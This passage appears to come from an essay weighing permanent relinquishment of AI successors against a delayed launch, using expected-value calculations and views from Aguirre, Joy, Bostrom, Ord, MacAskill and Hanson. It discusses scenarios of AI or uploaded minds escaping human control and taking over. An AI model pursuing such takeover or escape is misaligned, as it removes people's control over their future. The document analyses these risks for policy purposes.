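A civilisation could relinquish AI successors and keep most other technology, including a great deal of AI. Aguirre thinks people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without building superhuman general systems. One example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that trained GPT-4. Sharpe describes another of Aguirre's proposals, under which developers could build AI that is autonomous, general or highly intelligent, perhaps even any two of these, but not all three.

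Others would give up much more. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) calls for limits on genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics. H.F., a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a future in which humans remain the dominant species for more than 10,000 years without advanced AI or mind uploading, and everyone still dies within about a century of being born.

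Even relinquishing only AI successors may take more than refusing to launch them, because AI could take over humanity's role without a launch. Joy quotes a passage in which people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually society becomes too complex for humans to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy was disturbed to learn that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage, but still saw some merit in it. To prevent this, a civilisation would have to limit its reliance on the AI tools it kept, and it might not notice when it had come to rely on them too much.

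### Whether one generation can decide for all the others

Later generations may be unable to call back AI successors once they are launched, but they can always reverse a decision not to launch them. If the chance of reversal is 1% each century, the decision will last 10,000 years on average and has practically no chance of lasting a million. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the chance of reversal would have to be no more than about one in 14,000 per century.

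One generation could try to stop later ones from building AI successors by suppressing the necessary knowledge. Joy doubts that anyone can suppress ideas once they are known, since people can copy them freely and don't have to mine and refine them like uranium. A world government might manage it, but one that could suppress an idea for a million years could suppress almost anything else too, and that power might be as dangerous as the technology.

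In practice, then, "never" would have to mean that each generation in a long series refused to build AI successors. This is coherent, and it differs from the endless postponement in the wine and apple puzzles. A civilisation that keeps postponing the launch of AI successors never gets the benefits it wants from them, whereas one that decides against them because it thinks it is better off without them loses nothing it wanted by never launching them.

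### Why permanent stagnation counts as a catastrophe

On the astronomical-stakes view, giving up most of the future is a disaster even if nobody suffers from it. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom listed permanent stagnation as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the point at which its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible.

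Ord also counts getting locked into a bad set of futures as an existential catastrophe. Refusing all further progress would qualify if nobody could ever reverse the decision and it ruled out most of what humanity could have achieved.

Critics find this conclusion absurd. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, would call it a catastrophe even if Earth were a peaceful and ecologically balanced paradise for hundreds of millions of years. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risk, argues that the field's dominant approach represents too few people's values because it relies too heavily on total utilitarianism and on hopes of transforming humanity through technology.

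If value adds up across lives, the paradise would fall far short of the best possible future. On Bostrom's lower estimate, ten billion people on Earth would be one ten-trillionth of the possible population. Calling the paradise a catastrophe implies only that a much better future was possible, not that life there would be bad. Someone who still finds that description absurd has good reason to doubt that value adds up across lives.

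Never building AI successors need not lead to stagnation, because humanity could keep improving its medicine, institutions and spacecraft. Whether it would lose most of its potential depends on how much it could achieve without AI successors.

### When never launching would be better

Let h be the share of the achievable value that a future without AI successors would realise if it lasted, and let s be its chance of lasting. Suppose also that a failed launch is worth nothing, and leave aside any losses while waiting. Never launching is then better when

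h × s > 1 − p,

where p is the launch risk at the best launch date. The table gives the highest risk at which launching would still be worthwhile.

| Share of achievable value without AI successors (h) | Chance of lasting (s) | Highest acceptable launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 14.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 41.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 99% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner found a roughly 65% chance of lasting in their main simulation. With a constant background risk, s would be zero, so on this comparison relinquishment makes sense only for a civilisation that can make itself very safe by other means.

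Never building AI successors also makes more sense if safety research stalls. In the earlier example with a 10% floor on the launch risk and a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best time to launch was after 24 years, when the launch risk was about 11%. Including the danger of waiting, that launch is worth about 87% of a guaranteed success today. This is slightly better than a future without AI successors, which is worth 85.5% if h is 0.9 and s is 0.95. If the floor were 15%, no launch date would beat that future.

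If failed successors have value v, the highest acceptable risk becomes (1 − h × s) / (1 − v). In the row with a limit of 14.5%, the limit would fall to about 7% if failed successors were as bad as good ones are good, and rise to 29% if they were half as valuable as good ones.

These figures compare launching with never launching, but a civilisation could also wait and decide later. Suppose never launching is worth 85.5%, and there is an even chance that researchers will eventually make possible a launch worth 95%. Waiting is then worth about 90% on average. A permanent ban would be better only if waiting added more than about a 5% chance that someone would launch too early and destroy everything.

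Aguirre gives two reasons to think this danger could be large. Once a company has spent heavily on a powerful system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will try to steal it. These are reasons to ban building such systems while the danger lasts, but they support a permanent ban only if the danger is permanent.

### Settling space without AI successors

The value of h depends heavily on whether humans could settle space themselves. At 10% of light speed, a ship would take about 40 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and about a million years to cross the Milky Way. Humans might spread through the galaxy in stages, with each settlement sending out the next ships. But the Andromeda galaxy is 25 million years away at that speed. A ship would have to sustain a population for nearly a million generations, or carry embryos for machines to raise on arrival.

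If value adds up across galaxies and humans could never leave the Local Group, h would be at most about three in a billion, since the Local Group makes up only one in 360 million of the galaxies reachable today. Almost any launch risk would then be acceptable. If humans could settle the other reachable galaxies with limited AI tools, h might be close to 1. But nobody knows whether a machine could run an intergalactic settlement for millions of years without being an AI successor itself.

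Enhanced humans might be better able than ordinary ones to reach other galaxies. People could alter their genes to live longer or think more clearly, or copy their minds onto computers that could survive the journey. But minds that people can copy, speed up and edit could also escape human control, or change until they no longer cared about what their makers valued. A civilisation that gave up AI successors because of these dangers might have to give up uploaded minds too. That would protect it from a similar takeover, but might leave it with no practical way to reach other galaxies.

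### Technologies too dangerous to have

Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought the most dangerous new technologies differed from older weapons because they could copy themselves, so one robot could become many. Individuals or small groups might also build these technologies using knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons required rare materials and large facilities.

Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. One was to build defences, such as tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous ones. He feared that the defensive machines might attack the natural world they were meant to protect. The other was to escape into space, but most people would have to stay behind, and those who left might take their problems with them. He concluded that the only realistic course was to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and to limit the pursuit of some kinds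 of knowledge.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable, and he favoured ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Inevitability is a strong claim, since people have held back from some technologies. Aguirre mentions human cloning and heritable genetic changes in humans. If a determined group could evade a ban, it could probably evade guidelines too.

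Joy's main precedent is less encouraging than he suggests. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally because it saw that others could easily copy them once it had done the difficult work. Most countries then joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The treaty still did some good because cheating did not destroy the world, whereas a permanent ban on AI successors might have to prevent every dangerous launch. Businesses would also have far more to gain from AI than they ever had from biological weapons.

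### Control, consent and attachment to human life

Better safety research would not necessarily answer Aguirre's case for an indefinite limit. If developers learn to build superhuman AI that always does what is good for people, it will have to disobey people when they ask for something harmful, so they won't fully control it. If it instead always obeys one government or company, rivals will see it as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it. Aguirre expects this to end in a ruinous war, in several hostile powers each with their own obedient AI, or in one group ruling over the others.

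On this argument, even a successful launch could take away people's control over their own future, which they have reason to keep. A civilisation that valued control highly enough might refuse to launch however low the risk. But Aguirre accepts that humanity might fare well after losing control, in which case refusing would mean turning down a good future to stay in charge. Control is also very unevenly shared today. Many people have almost no say in how their own country develops, let alone how the human species does.

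Aguirre wanted to limit AI to about the level of GPT-4, which took roughly 10²⁵ operations to train, because nobody knew how far AI could advance before people permanently lost control. Developers have since trained much larger models. Imposing that limit now would mean withdrawing systems that people already use, which Aguirre expected to be exceedingly difficult.

Häggström's demand for public consent is a different reason to refuse. Ord points out that his framework for comparing futures leaves out parts of morality other than value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. The h × s comparison leaves them out too. Someone could accept that a launch with a 5% risk has the higher expected value and still think it wrong to expose eight billion people to that risk without their consent.

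In a reply to Sharpe, Barnett argues that AI developers can't keep the benefits and leave the danger to everyone else, because a catastrophe would kill them too. That gives developers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't mean everyone else has consented to the risk, just as a driver who speeds still needs his passengers' permission even though he is also risking his own life.

A requirement of consent supports "not yet" better than "never", because people might agree later. It also creates difficulties for a permanent ban, because people who would die of diseases that AI could cure have not agreed to it, and later generations can't agree in advance to either building successors or banning them.

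H.F. asks why people can't simply accept the human condition as it was before anyone took smarter-than-human AI seriously. Joy similarly doubts that the near-immortality Kurzweil hopes for is the only possible utopia, or that it is worth a greater risk of extinction. He prefers the ideal of fraternity, in which people find happiness in the happiness of others. Both raise a consideration the calculations leave out, since a person can love human life with its present limits and not want to exchange it for an alternative that scores higher.

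But people have always lived with limits that their descendants were glad to lose. Before modern medicine, a large share of children died young, and a generation that chose to preserve human life exactly as it was would have preserved those deaths too. Attachment to a life of 100 years is a good reason not to force anyone to live longer, but a weak reason to stop others from trying. H.F. later gave up the proposal because a permanent halt to technological progress no longer seemed realistic.

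### Views that make the rest of the universe matter less

Relinquishment is much more attractive if a good future has little room for improvement. Suppose a hundred billion happy people would achieve 99% of the greatest possible value, and humanity could support them without AI successors. If that future had a 95% chance of lasting, launching successors would be a mistake at any risk above 6%.

The limit has to apply to the total value of the future, not just its value at any one time. Even if there is a cap on how good any single century could be, each additional century might be worth as much as the last. In that case, because people who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times as long as people who stayed on Earth, h would be no more than about 0.001 for those who stayed. Someone who accepts a limit on the total must also accept that saving billions more lives hardly matters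 once humanity has come close to that limit.

Someone who prioritises preventing suffering could also favour relinquishment. A civilisation that filled billions of galaxies might contain far more suffering than Earth ever has, even if most of its members were happy, and AI successors would make such a civilisation easier to build. On the strictest versions of this view, an empty galaxy is better than a settled one that contains any serious suffering, and h could be greater than 1.

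But relinquishment might do little to prevent the worst outcomes. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces Lukas Gloor's argument that most future suffering would probably come from scenarios in which events passed a point of no return and compassionate people lost control, rather than from people who had thought carefully about what to do. A civilisation wise enough to give up AI successors to prevent suffering would probably have built fairly humane ones, while the reckless developers most likely to cause terrible suffering would be the least likely to give them up. Humans could also spread suffering through space without AI successors, and compassionate successors might prevent suffering that humans could not.

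### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill favour a middle course called the *long reflection*. Humanity would first reduce existential risk almost to zero, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxies.

This would postpone a handover to AI successors without ruling it out. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them study moral philosophy and offer arguments. People would make the judgements, perhaps passing more decisions to AI over a very long period. The plan could therefore depend on AI systems far more capable than Aguirre would allow.

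Suggested lengths for the long reflection vary widely. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes a summary that gives Ord's figure as "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill's as perhaps a million years. The larger figure comes from a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, in which MacAskill says, "Perhaps it's a period of a million years or something." He later joked that it was not very surprising for a philosopher to suggest a million years of philosophy, but he also defended the idea, saying that a million years is very little time compared with the possible length of the future.

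MacAskill did not calculate that figure, and in another interview, which MichaelA also quotes, he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. The difference greatly affects safety. At a background risk of one in a million a year, roughly the danger from nature alone, humanity has a 1% chance of being destroyed during a 10,000-year reflection and a 63% chance during a million-year one. To keep the risk of the longer reflection to 1%, humanity would have to reduce the yearly danger to about one in 100 million. The loss of 0.02% of the reachable galaxies would be trivial by comparison.

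Hanson calls the idea of a long reflection "spectacularly bad". In today's world, he argues, many people's small choices push in the same direction and add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government much stronger and more intrusive than one that only guarded against nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection took a strong consensus, any small group could block its end, and it might last forever.

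Defenders of a long reflection could say that it need only block changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, so ordinary life could go on changing. But people could reverse almost anything short of extinction if they committed enough resources and coordinated well enough. The planners would still have to decide how hard a change must be to reverse before they forbade it, and a strict rule would require much of the control that Hanson fears.

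Reflection might also go badly in a society that had stopped changing. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a forum post, warns that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's reasoning and their capacity for moral progress. Philosophers who argued for 10,000 years might get worse at it. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are already too flawed to build powerful AI, partly because they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are, and that they may never correct these flaws.

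A long reflection therefore needs a stopping rule that doesn't depend on everyone agreeing. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with plenty of time would reach the same answer, but he also considered compromises. Part of civilisation could pursue art and ordinary human flourishing while another part pursued pure bliss. Or humanity could divide the universe equally among ten billion people and let them trade. MacAskill imagined each person getting perhaps a thousand galaxies, though by Ord's count each would get only two.

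He worried that many owners might miss the moral truth, if there is one. But dividing the galaxies could at least end the reflection while people still disagreed about what to do with them. Letting each owner decide whether to build AI successors would be harder, because successors launched in one galaxy could take over all the others.
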